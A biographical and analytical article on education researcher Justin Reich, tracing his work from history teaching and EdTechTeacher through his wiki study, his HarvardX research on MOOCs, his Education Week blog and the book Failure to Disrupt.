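# Justin Reich: from history teacher to director of MIT's Teaching Systems Lab

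## History teaching, EdTechTeacher and the doctoral study of wikis

Justin Reich is an American education researcher who studies how schools adopt new technology and how teachers learn to use it. He is an associate professor of Comparative Media Studies/Writing (CMS/W) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded and directs the Teaching Systems Lab, a research group that designs and studies ways for teachers to learn. According to the MIT News article *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*, he began teaching high school history in the early 2000s, co-founded EdTechTeacher, a consulting firm for schools, and earned a doctorate at Harvard in 2012. That year Harvard and MIT founded edX, a platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, usually for free and with little or no fixed schedule. Reich became a research fellow at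 HarvardX, Harvard's programme of courses and research on edX, and later moved to MIT. He published two books for educators, *Failure to Disrupt* in 2020 and *Iterate* in 2023, and MIT gave him tenure in 2024.

Nearly all of this work concerns educational technology, or edtech: the devices, software and online services that people use for teaching and learning. Much of it concerns K-12 schools, the American term for kindergarten through high school. Reich studies learning at scale, in environments with many learners and few experts to guide them. In a public conversation in November 2023, which Stanford Digital Education published as *Justin Reich on Failure to Disrupt*, he bet that teachers will use any new edtech to do what they were already doing, and that its benefits will go mostly to people who already have money, connections and technical skill, even when the product is free. He calls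 the second tendency the edtech Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. He encountered the first tendency as a teacher and consultant, and he measured both in his doctoral study of wikis, which are websites whose pages users can write and edit together.

### Wilderness medicine and a classroom with laptops

Reich's first job was teaching a short course in wilderness medicine. As he told Young (2023), in *Why Do Some Schools Get Better Quickly and Others Get Stuck?*, a volunteer in stage make-up would pretend to have an injury such as a broken leg, and the students had to improvise a splint from whatever was available. He taught the course 40 or 50 times a year, making a small change each time, such as moving a joke or altering a detail in a diagram, and watching whether the students understood sooner. People often told him he was the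 best teacher they had ever had, which he attributed to repetition.

Few schoolteachers get to repeat a lesson as often as Reich did in his medicine course. A history teacher may give a lesson on the French Revolution to two or three classes in one week and then not again for a year, after forgetting the details of what went wrong. Reich came to think that schools could do something about this, and it became the subject of *Iterate*. The medicine course is weak evidence that repetition improves teaching, because he judged his lessons largely by students' faces and compliments. In the same interview, he warns teachers that students may learn little from a lesson that goes smoothly, a point he credits to Ilana Horn of Vanderbilt University.

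Reich had always meant to be a schoolteacher. At the University of Virginia he earned a bachelor's degree in interdisciplinary studies and then an MA in history, with a thesis on the US national parks system. He then found a job at a private school in the Boston area, which neither MIT News nor EdTechTeacher's company biography, *Justin Reich*, names. The biography adds that he coached wrestling and outdoor activities. The Connected Learning Summit's conference biography, also titled *Justin Reich*, says he taught world history and history electives.

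The school's administrators gave Reich a cart of wireless laptops and encouraged him to find uses for them. By 2003 he had a one-to-one classroom, one in which every student has a computer or tablet. The class used FirstClass, a server-based system that Reich recalls doing nearly everything Google's education software does now. He says he was an early American teacher to have such a classroom, though not necessarily the first.

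Archives were digitising their holdings while Reich was teaching history, so he could build lessons around historical sources on the web. MIT News connects this with a view he still holds, that technology makes more difference in schools when it helps them follow changes in the practices of a discipline. Historians were starting to work with online archives, and a class with laptops could do the same. This plausibly explains why the laptops were useful in his lessons, but it is one teacher's memory of one private school, with a subject that happened to be changing at the right moment, and it includes no measure of what the students learned.

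### EdTechTeacher and two school visits

Reich founded EdTechTeacher with Tom Daccord, a colleague he remembers as entrepreneurial. Daccord had a similar background. According to EdTechTeacher's staff biography, *Tom Daccord*, he was a social studies teacher who spent seven years in a one-to-one laptop classroom, and he created Best of History Web Sites, a portal for teachers and students of history. The firm sold advice and training to schools that were making large technology purchases and whose teachers had to work out how to use what the schools had bought.

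EdTechTeacher counts its history from 2008, the best available date for its founding. In interviews, Reich goes from the laptops of 2003 to the company without giving a year. EdTechTeacher now offers training at schools, live online and through self-paced courses. Daccord also organised a series of the company's conferences on teaching with iPads. In *Why We Support Edcamp Boston* (2013), Reich explained that the company had for three years sponsored a local event that teachers organised for one another, paying mostly for lunch and T-shirts so that nobody had to buy a ticket.

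Reich was still co-director of EdTechTeacher in early 2012, while he was finishing his doctorate. The company now lists Tom Driscoll as owner and chief executive, and Reich and Daccord as co-founders and consultants.

Reich told Young about two visits from his consulting years that had stayed with him. One was to a school that had been among the first to buy an iPad for every student. Reich and his companions asked the students what excited them about the devices, which had cameras and a great many apps. The students kept naming Evernote, a note-taking program, because they could now carry one device instead of five notebooks. Reich roughly recalls that the school had spent $800 to $1,000 per child, yet the students were doing what they had done before with paper. He says this was typical of the schools he visited.

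The other visit was to a charter school in Southern California. Its teachers had adopted Google Docs early, and they described new ways of handling revision and having students write together. The practice had spread from English to social studies and science. When Reich asked how the school's leaders were helping, the teachers said they didn't think the leaders knew about it. The principals seemed to have helped only by not getting in the way.

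Reich concluded from this that teaching changes mainly when teachers learn from one another. He describes most teachers as "patient pragmatists" who wait for evidence from colleagues that a new practice helps students, and who will change if they get it. The story fits that view well, but it is weak evidence on its own. A visit to a school where the principal neglected teachers' use of software and nothing came of it would not have been memorable, so benign neglect may look more effective in hindsight than it is. Reich also relied on what the teachers told him, and he does not report any comparison of the students' writing before and after.

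Reich would visit a district a couple of years after it had bought its computers, perhaps for half a million dollars, and ask whether the investment was working. Often the answer was that nobody knew, or that nobody had been sure what it was for. A consultant visiting schools could see good and bad uses of technology but couldn't tell how common either was.

### The Harvard doctorate

Reich went to the Harvard Graduate School of Education to research that question. In November 2011, when the Connected Learning Alliance interviewed him for *Connecting the K-12 Classroom to the 21st Century* (2011), he was in his fifth year as a doctoral student and held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society.

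Sources differ on Reich's degree. MIT News calls it a PhD, while the biographies from EdTechTeacher and from his own laboratory (MIT Teaching Systems Lab, *Justin Reich*) say only "doctorate". It was almost certainly an Ed.D., a doctorate of education. *Ed.D. and Ed.L.D. Candidates Defend Dissertations* (Anderson, 2014) announced that spring's public defences at the school, with candidates from two programmes, the Ed.D. and the Ed.L.D., a doctorate in education leadership. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Harvard University Graduate School of Education*, a weak source, the Ed.L.D. takes three years, and the PhD replaced the Ed.D., which took its last new students in autumn 2013. Reich was in his fifth year in 2011, which fits only the Ed.D.

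At Harvard, Reich created and managed the Distributed Collaborative Learning Communities project, which studied how K-12 classes used social media. The Hewlett Foundation funded it through a programme on open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may use for free. Reich told the Connected Learning Alliance that social media had changed politics, business and journalism, and that there were good reasons to expect it to change education too, but that it had not. He openly wanted this change. He said he woke up picturing children at desks bolted to the floor while a teacher talked at them, and he saw his research as a way to press teachers to give learners more responsibility.

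### How the wiki study worked

Wikis suited Reich's research. They are designed to let several people write one document, which is close to what Reich hoped classrooms would do more of. They also record who changed what and when, so years later a researcher can trace how a class project developed without having observed the class.

Reich published the study with Richard Murnane and John Willett in early 2012, in issue 41:1 of *Educational Researcher*, a journal of the American Educational Research Association. Its title is *The State of Wiki Usage in U.S. K–12 Schools*, and its subtitle refers to using "Web 2.0 data warehouses" to judge the quality and fairness of online learning. "Web 2.0" was then a common term for sites whose users supply the content, and the "data warehouses" are the records of past activity that those sites keep.

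The researchers drew a representative random sample from nearly 180,000 public wikis. Random selection matters more than the large number, because people who learn about wikis from conference talks and prize lists mostly see admirable projects. Reich wrote in the announcement of the paper, Reich (2012), *The State of Wiki Usage in U.S. K-12 Schools*, that the best examples amazed and inspired him, and he singled out the Flat Classroom Projects, in which students practise working together across cultures. A random sample includes such projects only in proportion to how common they are, and it also includes wikis that teachers set up and never opened again.

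The team built a scoring tool, the Wiki Quality Instrument, to assess the wikis in its sample. It measured the opportunities a wiki gave students to develop what educators at the time called 21st-century skills, such as expert thinking, complex communication and new media literacy. A score of zero meant that students had no opportunity to take part. The researchers could also work out each wiki's lifetime from its history, which let them distinguish projects that ran for a term from those that ended within a day.

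### What Reich, Murnane and Willett found

They sorted the wikis into four types of use:

- trial wikis and sites where teachers shared resources: 40%
- sites where teachers delivered content to students: 34%
- individual student assignments and portfolios: 25%
- collaborative student presentations and workspaces: 1%

Students contributed little or nothing to about three quarters of the wikis. In another quarter, they contributed only individual work. Students made something together in only one wiki in a hundred, although that is the purpose of the software.

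Surveys had suggested that teachers used wikis in livelier ways. Audrey Watters, who covered the study for Hack Education, a site about education technology, noted that some 40% of teachers said they used blogs or wikis in class, and that teachers said they used wikis to build students' communication and collaboration skills. Both statements can be honest and still mislead, because a teacher who posts homework on a wiki does use one. The producers of Radio Berkman, the Berkman Center's podcast, found the 1% figure so striking that they did their own reporting for a follow-up episode, *RB 194* (2012).

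Reich saw the result as part of a pattern some thirty years old, in which a few teachers do remarkable things with a new technology and most use it to extend what they already do. The iPad school had been another example. Hack Education reported his point that offline classrooms don't offer much collaboration either, with open discussion in fewer than 10% of class periods. This suggests that the lack of collaboration on the wikis reflected teachers' usual practice more than a failure of the software.

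The other main finding was that wikis from schools serving low-income students offered fewer opportunities to develop these skills and did not last as long as wikis from schools serving affluent students. Half the wikis from Title I schools, which receive extra federal money because they have many children from poor families, scored zero on the quality instrument, compared with 30% of wikis from other schools. The median Title I wiki lasted 6.5 days, and 42% lasted no more than a day.

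This gap is hard to explain by access to the tool, because someone at every school in the sample, including the poorer ones, had already got online and created a wiki. Reich later explained such patterns to a Stanford Digital Education audience using a distinction from a paper by Paul Attewell, which separates a digital divide in who has the technology from a second divide in what people do with it. Richer students, and those from the majority culture, more often get creative and complex tasks with an adult to help, while poorer students more often get drill exercises to do alone. The wiki figures reflect the second divide and are evidence against the hope that giving a tool away will narrow the gap. Reich had already made that argument in late 2011 about open educational resources, which his funder's programme existed to promote.

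### Limits of the data

The instrument scored opportunities to develop skills, but nobody tested the students. A class could have learned little from filling a collaborative wiki, or a good deal from a page of links that scored zero. The choice of skills also reflected a view of good teaching that Reich held openly and that his company was in business to promote. That would be more of a worry if the results had been favorable to the tools. Still, the scale gave no credit to a teacher who wanted a wiki only as a noticeboard and got a good one.

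The Berkman Klein Center's introduction to its interview with Reich in *RB 192* describes the wikis as publicly accessible, but teachers who put children's work online have an obvious reason to keep the site private. If collaborative projects were password-protected more often than noticeboards were, the 1% figure is too low by an unknown amount. Page histories can also miss collaboration. When three students plan a page together at one computer and one of them types, the log may show only one author.

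The percentages also count wikis, so they give little direct information about teachers or pupils. Starting a wiki takes minutes, and a teacher might abandon four before running a fifth all year with ninety students. The count would show four failures and one success. The 40% that were trial or resource-sharing wikis don't represent much waste either, since a wiki dropped after a day took little time or money. Reich himself qualified his conclusion by noting that the data stop around 2010.

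The income gap is the study's most important finding for policy, but also the one it explains least. Schools that receive Title I money differ from others in many ways, including their computers, technical support, testing pressure and teacher turnover, and any of these could shorten the life of a wiki. Title I status also describes schools rather than individual students, so the figures can't show how poorer students fared in richer schools. They do support the claim that there was a large gap between the two kinds of school, even though both were already using wikis.

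Reich said at the time that the study was meant to describe, not prescribe. Hack Education reported that he still gave teachers and administrators some modest advice, which was to be clear about a wiki project's learning goals and ground rules and to train teachers in the pedagogy as well as the software. The advice is sensible, but it comes from his experience with schools, since the study did not compare wikis with clear goals to wikis without them.

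He took up some of the open questions himself in two further papers, which he presented at AERA's annual meeting in April 2012 and described in Reich (2012), *Are Great Wikis Born or Made?*. One followed the development of wikis over time. The other, *Just Posting in the Same Place?*, examined how much students on a shared wiki actually collaborated. He called both works in progress, with some findings but nothing ready to publish.

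By then Reich was as interested in the usage records as in the wikis themselves. Online learning environments continuously log everything their users do, and he and his colleagues had been considering calling these records SCRIBL data, for "Scalable, Real-time, Individual Behavior and Learning". He thought the data might allow new kinds of assessment in K-12 schools. He finished his doctorate just as the universities behind edX began to collect similar records on their online students.

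## Research on massive open online courses at HarvardX

Reich started at HarvardX on 3 June 2013 as the first Richard L. Menschel HarvardX Research Fellow, a title he shared from July with Sergiy Nesterko. Reich (2013) wrote *Starting as a Research Fellow with HarvardX* during his new-employee orientation. In it, he said he would study how people learned on the platform and help Harvard's faculty build courses that served students better and produced better evidence about online learning.

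The work attracted Reich partly because several rich universities would now pay people to analyse usage records like the ones behind his wiki study. He had also watched about two dozen law and other graduate students spend a weekend drafting intellectual property rules for HarvardX. They had nothing to gain from it, and one of their main concerns was how to open the courses to people without access to a good education.

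Reich published three worries in the same post. The first was that universities might use online courses to justify cutting faculty or hiring more adjuncts, who usually teach on short contracts, rather than let computers do the teaching they do well and move staff to where students need them. He thought it more likely that the courses would prove mostly irrelevant, ending up as "talking textbooks with auto-graded worksheets" that suited some students in some circumstances. His deepest concern was that already privileged people would get most of the benefit, as with the wikis. Early figures from Edinburgh were consistent with this concern, as 30% of its MOOC participants had a bachelor's degree and another 40% had a graduate degree as well.

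### Studying his employer's project

Harvard was now paying Reich to evaluate a project it had publicised heavily. He used to open talks by joking that he had as much academic freedom as any untenured researcher studying his employer's $30 million project: "Which is to say, some." When he announced his move to MIT two years later in *A New PK12 Initiative at MIT and a New Role for Me*, Reich (2015) wrote that he had in fact been almost entirely free to choose his questions and that nobody had influenced what he published. He gave much of the credit for this freedom to Andrew Ho, who chaired the HarvardX research committee.

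Reich was not a neutral witness when he left, since he thanked his chairman and hoped to work with him again. His publications are better evidence of his freedom to publish, and several were unflattering to Harvard's project. But outsiders could not easily check his work. For example, Hansen and Reich (2015) released their analysis code for *Democratizing Education?*, but only researchers approved by the HarvardX committee could see individual students' records.

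### The first year of courses

Reich's first large study at HarvardX was a joint report with MIT in January 2014. Ho, Reich and colleagues (2014), in *HarvardX and MITx*, asked who had registered for the universities' first 17 courses on edX and what those people had done. It was a descriptive study, with no experiment. The team counted 841,687 registrations from 597,692 people between autumn 2012 and summer 2013, and divided them by how far each registrant got:

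- earned a certificate: 43,196 (5%)
- viewed at least half the course without earning one: 35,937 (4%)
- viewed less than half: 469,702 (56%)
- never opened the course material: 292,852 (35%)

Ho and colleagues argued that it was misleading to judge MOOCs by the standards of an ordinary university class, where a 5% completion rate would be disastrous. They reasoned that registering for a MOOC was free, took a few clicks and required no commitment. Some people registered only to look around, and others registered after it was too late to earn a certificate.

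Their best example was the appearance of edX's president, Anant Agarwal, on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical news show, on 24 July 2013. Registrations in HarvardX courses rose from 406 that day to 1,356 the next. The number of each day's registrants who eventually earned certificates doubled, from 12 to 24 on five-day averages. The certification rate still fell, from 3.2% to 2.5%, although the courses had not got worse. An administrator could raise the rate by restricting registration or lowering the standard for a certificate.

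This argument was convenient for Harvard and MIT, but the arithmetic is right. Intention clearly matters, though it explains only part of the low completion rate. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that between 12% and 18% of learners who had said in a survey that they intended to finish a course did so, depending on the year, compared with between 3% and 6% of all participants.

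The report also contained early evidence on Reich's question about privilege. Men aged 26 or older with a bachelor's degree were the most typical registrants, but they made up less than a third of the total. A third of all registrants had no more than a high school education, and 2.7% came from the countries that the United Nations lists as least developed. Ho and colleagues could say little about social class because nobody had systematically collected data on it, or on what registrants already knew. Tony Bates, a writer on online learning, noted in his summary of the report that the researchers had designed their study only after the courses had run.

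### Phil Hill's criticism and "Rebooting MOOC Research"

Phil Hill, an analyst who writes for the education technology site e-Literate, criticised the Harvard and MIT research in June 2014. *The Quotable Justin Reich* (Hill, 2015) recounts his objection that the universities had released totals for whole courses, from which readers could learn almost nothing about how a student's behaviour changed over time, such as whether students posted more or less in the forums as a course went on or stopped watching the videos. Hill thought the University of Phoenix, a for-profit institution, did this better, though he admitted he was relying on its own unverified account. In a second post he suggested that edX's design was partly to blame, because it organised its records around courses and made it hard to follow one learner.

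Reich replied in the comments. He largely agreed that nobody had yet done the long-term analysis of individual learners that Hill wanted, but disagreed about the effect of edX's design and about what data were available. He also doubted that more elaborate analysis of clicks would be very useful without good measures of learning.

Both men had a point. The records did allow researchers to follow edX learners from year to year, as Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente later did. But Hill said in 2015 that many MOOC researchers had complained to him about how long it took to piece together one learner's history from the raw files. Better-organised records would have saved them time, but would not have shown what anyone had learned.

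Reich set out his side of the argument in "Rebooting MOOC Research", which *Science* published in January 2015, while he was still at Harvard. He wrote that researchers had terabytes of data on students' clicks but "very little understanding of what changed in their heads". Studies repeatedly found that students who did more got better marks, a result that he pointed out did not require trillions of logged events to discover. Most courses lacked tests good enough to show learning, so researchers measured activity instead. Activity can be a misleading measure, because a video that confuses students may teach them more than one they enjoy.

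He also criticised the experiments, in which researchers often added something small to a finished course, such as a motivational message. If the teaching was bad, a successful message would only get more people to take part in it. Studies of single courses also could not show whether a result would hold elsewhere. Reich wanted researchers to help design courses and their assessments from the start, which would require the instructors' cooperation.

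This was a partial retreat from his earlier hopes, since he had given the clickstream data as a reason for taking the fellowship. Hill welcomed the article but thought it should have discussed the reports of the MOOC Research Initiative, some of which had dealt with the same problems. Slides for a 2024 MIT course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, contain much the same conclusion as Reich's: the data captured plenty of behavior but not much about learning, and designing a course that produces new insight into learning costs far more than just designing a course.

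### Social background and access

Reich left Harvard for MIT in July 2015. The four remaining studies appeared after that, although all of them used data from Harvard's courses.

He wrote the first, *Democratizing Education?*, with John Hansen of Harvard. They asked whether free courses were reaching people who lacked other opportunities, as advocates had promised. They separately measured Attewell's two digital divides, in access and in use.

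Their data came from 68 Harvard and MIT courses offered between 2012 and 2014. edX asked users for a postal address, which let the researchers match 164,198 American participants aged 13 to 69 to a census block group, a neighbourhood of roughly 1,500 people with known income and education levels. That was 57% of American participants in the age range. Some participants had also reported their parents' education.

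Participants lived in neighbourhoods where the median household income averaged $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000. An extra $20,000 in neighbourhood income was associated with 27% higher odds of taking part, and an extra year of average neighbourhood schooling with 69% higher odds.

Background made much less difference to whether adults finished. Across all ages, neighbourhood had a statistically significant but small association with earning a certificate. Background mattered more among teenagers. Those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate, compared with similar teenagers in the same course whose parents had no degree.

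Neighbourhood averages are a rough guide to a person's own income, and 43% of the American participants were missing from the analysis. But Hansen and Reich ran several checks and found, for instance, that the pattern held within states and counties, so it wasn't just that MOOCs were popular in rich parts of the country. The evidence that affluent Americans used these courses more is therefore strong. But an observational study like this one can't settle whether the courses widened educational inequality, as Hansen and Reich acknowledged. They gave *Sesame Street* as a warning. Early research found that advantaged children watched the programme more and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it had narrowed a gap in readiness for school.

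### An exercise to close the global gap

The next study, *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs* (Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues, 2017), tried to reduce inequality between countries. People in less-developed countries completed courses at lower rates, and slow internet connections and weak English were obvious explanations. The team, which included Reich, tested social identity threat as another explanation. This is the fear that others will think you less capable because of the group you belong to, and it can take up attention that a student needs for the work.

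They ran randomised experiments in two courses. According to Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds* (2017), the first was a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners in the study, and the second a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Each learner did one short activity at the start. MIT News' *Small interventions, big effects* describes the three versions:

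- a values exercise, in which learners wrote about how the course reflected what mattered most to them
- a belonging exercise, in which they read accounts from past students and wrote some advice of their own
- a control exercise about study skills, which the researchers expected to have no effect

Both exercises greatly increased persistence among learners in less-developed countries, in some cases doubling it. The values exercise raised their completion rate from 17% to 41%, which was higher than the rate in developed countries. But in one of the two courses, the exercise slightly lowered completion among learners in developed countries.

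A few minutes of writing rarely has so large an effect. Only 16% of the learners in the Stanford experiment, or about 370 people, were in less-developed countries, and the team had to divide them among the three activities. The results also came from only two courses, which can't represent hundreds. The writing exercise was the kind of small addition to an existing course that Reich had criticised two years earlier, and the researchers measured persistence and completion, not learning. They had begun a much larger test in September 2016, before *Science* published the first result.

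### "The MOOC pivot"

While that test was running, Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, also at MIT, looked at why MOOC companies were changing their business. The companies had promised to bring university teaching to people around the world who had none. By October 2018, edX had joined its competitors in offering online master's degrees for professionals and had started charging for material that used to be free.

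Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every course Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. The 261 courses, many of which ran more than once, had 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million learners.

The first was that few learners came back. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another Harvard or MIT course the next year. The rate fell with each new group, reaching about 10% for those who started in 2016–17 according to the paper's supplementary table, or 7% according to its main text. Reich told EdSurge (2019) that there are "natural moments to stop taking courses", which makes it hard to build a business on the courses. The figures somewhat exaggerate the loss to edX as a whole, since they don't count learners who moved on to another university's edX course as returning. In e-Literate's *MOOCs in Decline*, Hill noted that the companies made up for falling numbers at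 individual universities by signing up more universities.

The second finding, that nearly all the growth had come from the world's most affluent countries, is stronger than the paper's own figures support. Enrolments rose from about 347,000 in 2012–13 to a peak of 2.9 million in 2015–16. Countries in the top group of the United Nations' development index supplied about 62% of that increase and about 75% of the increase in certificates. In 2017–18 about 1.5% of enrolments from the top group led to a certificate, compared with 0.5% from the lowest group, which made up only 3% of enrolments. By then learners generally had to pay for a certificate, so price probably explains some of this difference.

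The third problem was low completion. The share of participants who finished fell from 5.0% in 2013–14 to 3.1% in 2017–18, despite years of investment in courses and research. Only about half of those who paid for a certificate track finished.

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that MOOCs would mainly serve people who were already educated. This pattern is consistent with MOOC companies' shift to master's degrees, but the data can't show that it caused the shift because they don't cover the companies' decisions or finances.

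### The larger trial

The team that ran the two-course experiments expected the larger study to confirm their results. The study took two and a half years. Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, quotes Reich as saying they thought it would take six to nine months and that they would "publish it and be heroes".

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested short exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), 269,169 students took part between September 2016 and May 2019. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of five exercises or to a control group, and publicly registered their predictions before analysing the data. One exercise was the values exercise from 2017. Others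 asked students to plan when they would study, or to choose someone who would hold them to account. Yeomans and Reich (2017) had found that planning increased completion in three HarvardX courses, and Young puts the gain in earlier research at up to 29%.

None of the five exercises significantly raised completion overall. The planning exercises increased activity for the first few weeks, and then the effect faded.

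The 2017 result did not generalize to all courses. According to the Harvard Gazette, the values exercise helped students in less-developed countries only in courses that already had a gap between them and students in richer countries. In those courses it raised completion by almost 3%, compared with a rise from 17% to 41% in 2017. The smaller effect appeared in both years of the trial, which makes it less likely to be due to chance. In some courses without a gap, the exercises had the opposite effect.

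An instructor would therefore need to know in advance whether a course would have a gap. Kizilcec and colleagues tried to predict this with machine learning and mostly failed. They also used machine learning to try to choose the best exercise for each student, but this worked no better than assigning exercises at random or giving none.

Reich told Young that the experience was "depressing, frustrating and deflating", and he described it in his book *Failure to Disrupt*, which came out that September. He left open the possibility that such exercises could work, and wanted researchers who find something that works in one place to ask what they would have to change for it to work in another. That is reasonable, but having to adapt the exercises makes them much less attractive, because their main appeal was that any course could add one with almost no effort or expense.

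### The 2013 concerns and the results

Reich's deepest concern, about privilege, has the most support. Affluent Americans were more likely to take the courses, people in rich countries were more likely to finish them, and the most promising attempt to close the gap in completion had only a small effect. The courses still reached many people without degrees, including about 234,000 who registered in the first year.

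He was less right that the courses would be mostly irrelevant. As he had expected, they did not transform universities, but demand for them did not simply fade after 2018. UIS (2020), a University of Illinois Springfield news page, carried a report that more than 20 million people registered for Coursera courses between mid-March and November 2020, a 360% increase on the same period of 2019, and that edX gained 10 million users. Registrations are weak evidence of benefit, as Reich and his colleagues had warned in their first report. Levin (2024), in *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education*, nevertheless credits online education with a substantial effect on the labor market and expects it to bring cheap, good teaching to many more people. Richard Levin used to run Coursera, which gives him a personal reason to be optimistic.

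None of these studies tested the concern about faculty jobs. Harvard Magazine's *MOOCs in the Classroom, and for Degrees* describes a 2016 review by MIT scholars who expected online material to give teachers more time to work with students in person, as Reich had hoped. However, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente expected the online master's degrees to involve less contact with instructors than typical American online degrees for professionals. They expected the degrees to cost a half or a quarter as much, mostly because of this reduced contact, larger classes and more automatic marking.

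## The Education Week blog and two books on technology and school change

While studying MOOCs, Reich also wrote for teachers and school leaders. His blog, EdTech Researcher, ran on the website of *Education Week*, an American newspaper about schools, from 9 April 2012 to 31 October 2018. In July 2015 he invited Beth Holland, who was beginning a doctorate, to join. In his last post, *Farewell to EdTech Researcher* (2018), published on 30 October, Reich counted 303 posts. The next day, in her 90th and last article, *Farewell and Thank You to EdTech Researcher*, Holland (2018) explained that *Education Week* had decided to end the blog. The blog's home page also lists Douglas Kiang, a computer science teacher at Punahou School.

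Reich's favourite posts were close readings of single studies, often written at the request of a teacher or journalist. He tried to explain what each study showed, what it could not establish and how a school might use it. He worried that new data and methods were making education research impenetrable to people who work in schools.

### The algebra trial

His post on Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that chooses maths problems and hints according to how a student is doing, shows how he did this. In August 2013 the edtech news site EdSurge announced in its newsletter that a "HUGE STUDY" had validated the program, and the program's publisher, Carnegie Learning, advertised that algebra learning "doubles". Reich (2013) went through the trial behind these headlines in *The Headlines Versus The Study in Blended Algebra Program*. The research organisation RAND had carried out the trial with the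 US Department of Education.

RAND's researchers sorted 147 schools in seven states into pairs of similar schools and randomly chose one of each pair to use the program. More than 18,000 students took part, with tests at the beginning and end of the year. Reich gave the results in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely students' scores vary. After adjustment for earlier scores and other differences, the Cognitive Tutor students compared with the others as follows:

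- high school, first year: 0.10 lower, not statistically significant
- high school, second year: 0.21 higher
- middle school, first year: no difference
- middle school, second year: slightly higher, not statistically significant

The "doubling" came entirely from the second high school result. Students typically gained about 0.21 standard deviations in a year, so an extra 0.21 doubled the gain, but this did not mean that they learned two years of algebra in one. RAND described the same effect as moving a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. Reich also pointed out that the Cognitive Tutor students had started with lower scores despite random assignment, by about 0.33 standard deviations in the middle schools, which made the comparison less reliable. He called the findings "mixed, but encouraging".

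When teachers who had used the program before did no better in the second year than teachers new to it, Reich concluded too quickly that better teaching probably didn't explain the improvement. John Pane, the study's lead author, replied that the trial might have had too few teachers to detect a difference, and that other studies had found scores dipping when teachers first tried something new. In a follow-up, *Educational Research* (2013), Reich accepted this as a good point, though not a decisive one. He recalled that Murnane, his doctoral adviser, had once edited a grant application so that it promised to "address" its research questions instead of answering them. Reich wrote that even a good trial shows only what works on average, while a teacher needs to know for whom it works and under what conditions.

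### The Khan Academy post

Reich's most popular post was *Don’t Use Khan Academy without Watching this First*, published on 21 June 2012. Khan Academy is a free website of instructional videos and practice problems, founded by Salman Khan. Two teacher educators, David Coffey and John Golden, had filmed themselves heckling one of its videos, on multiplying and dividing positive and negative integers. Reich (2012) told schools to watch their satire before using the site.

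Coffey and Golden caught Khan using wrong terms and saying "plus" when he meant "positive". Their more serious complaint was that he gave students rules to memorise and then told them to think in their own time about why the rules applied. For many maths teachers, getting students to think about that is the most important part of the job. Reich agreed that Khan Academy taught only procedures, which he considered useful but not the most important part of maths. He still thought every young person should have an account.

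Khan Academy withdrew the video within a day or so, and Khan quickly uploaded new ones that dealt with many of the criticisms. Khan denied neglecting concepts, and Reich acknowledged that he should do more research and reconsider his own position. By the end of that summer, in *Khan Critiques* (2012), Reich thought the dispute was really about whether schools should use technology to do old things more efficiently or to do new things. He rejected the defence that the site's popularity proved its quality. In an experiment by Derek Muller, people preferred simple science videos but learned nothing from them. They found videos about common misconceptions confusing but learned more from them.

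### *Failure to Disrupt*

Reich wrote his first book on technology and school change after an agent approached him following a talk about MOOCs and told him to write one. Harvard University Press published *Failure to Disrupt* in 2020, a few months into the pandemic, but he had written it before schools closed. He wanted to help schools judge the claims of technology enthusiasts before committing money and teachers' time. Many of his MIT students remembered smartboards arriving in their middle schools and going unused.

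In a 2020 talk, which MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing published as a transcript, Reich contrasted two attitudes to edtech. People with the attitude he calls "charismatic", a term from the researcher Morgan Ames, expect new technology to replace existing schools. Tinkerers look for modest improvements and expect schools to fit the technology into what they already do. Reich sides with the tinkerers and advises them to begin by asking what a new product most resembles. He sorts technologies for learning at scale into three kinds, according to who decides what a learner does next.

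An instructor directs most MOOCs. After his research at HarvardX, Reich concluded that these courses suit people earning their second master's degree. He admires Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science, which had about 12,000 students by his 2023 estimate, but he knew of no other university that had duplicated it.

Adaptive tutors, such as Cognitive Tutor and parts of Khan Academy, mark a student's answer and use an algorithm to choose an easier or harder problem next. According to Reich, decades of work on these tools have produced some progress in maths, computer science and early language learning, but not in learning to read. In 2011 Khan proposed that students learn most skills at their own pace on computers, but by 2019, after starting a private school, he recommended ordinary teaching four days a week and Khan Academy on the fifth. Ken Koedinger and colleagues had reported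 in 1997 that much the same arrangement worked slightly better than ordinary teaching in Pittsburgh schools. Reich joked that Khan Academy could have learned from a trip to the library what it learned by spending about $150 million in donations. This is a little unfair, since the money also paid for lessons that people around the world use.

Newer evidence from Khan Academy also suggests modest gains. It reports an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations in a randomised trial of extra maths help. Fourteen of the 18 schools used other online tools in their comparison groups, so the figure doesn't measure the site's full benefit compared with using no software. Another study covered about 200,000 students, who used the site for an average of only 10 to 15 minutes a week instead of the recommended 30, according to Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*.

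In the third kind, learners guide one another. Reich's example is Scratch, a programming platform from MIT where children share what they make. Adults learn similarly when they pick up make-up techniques or video game tactics from strangers online. This works well when people choose the subject and can leave when they lose interest, but schools have required subjects, short class periods and individual marks. Teachers who install Scratch without learning the ideas behind it often have a whole class build the same greeting card, step by step.

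### The four dilemmas

Reich bets that people will use any new edtech in familiar ways and benefit from it unequally. These tendencies are also two of the book's four "as-yet intractable dilemmas".

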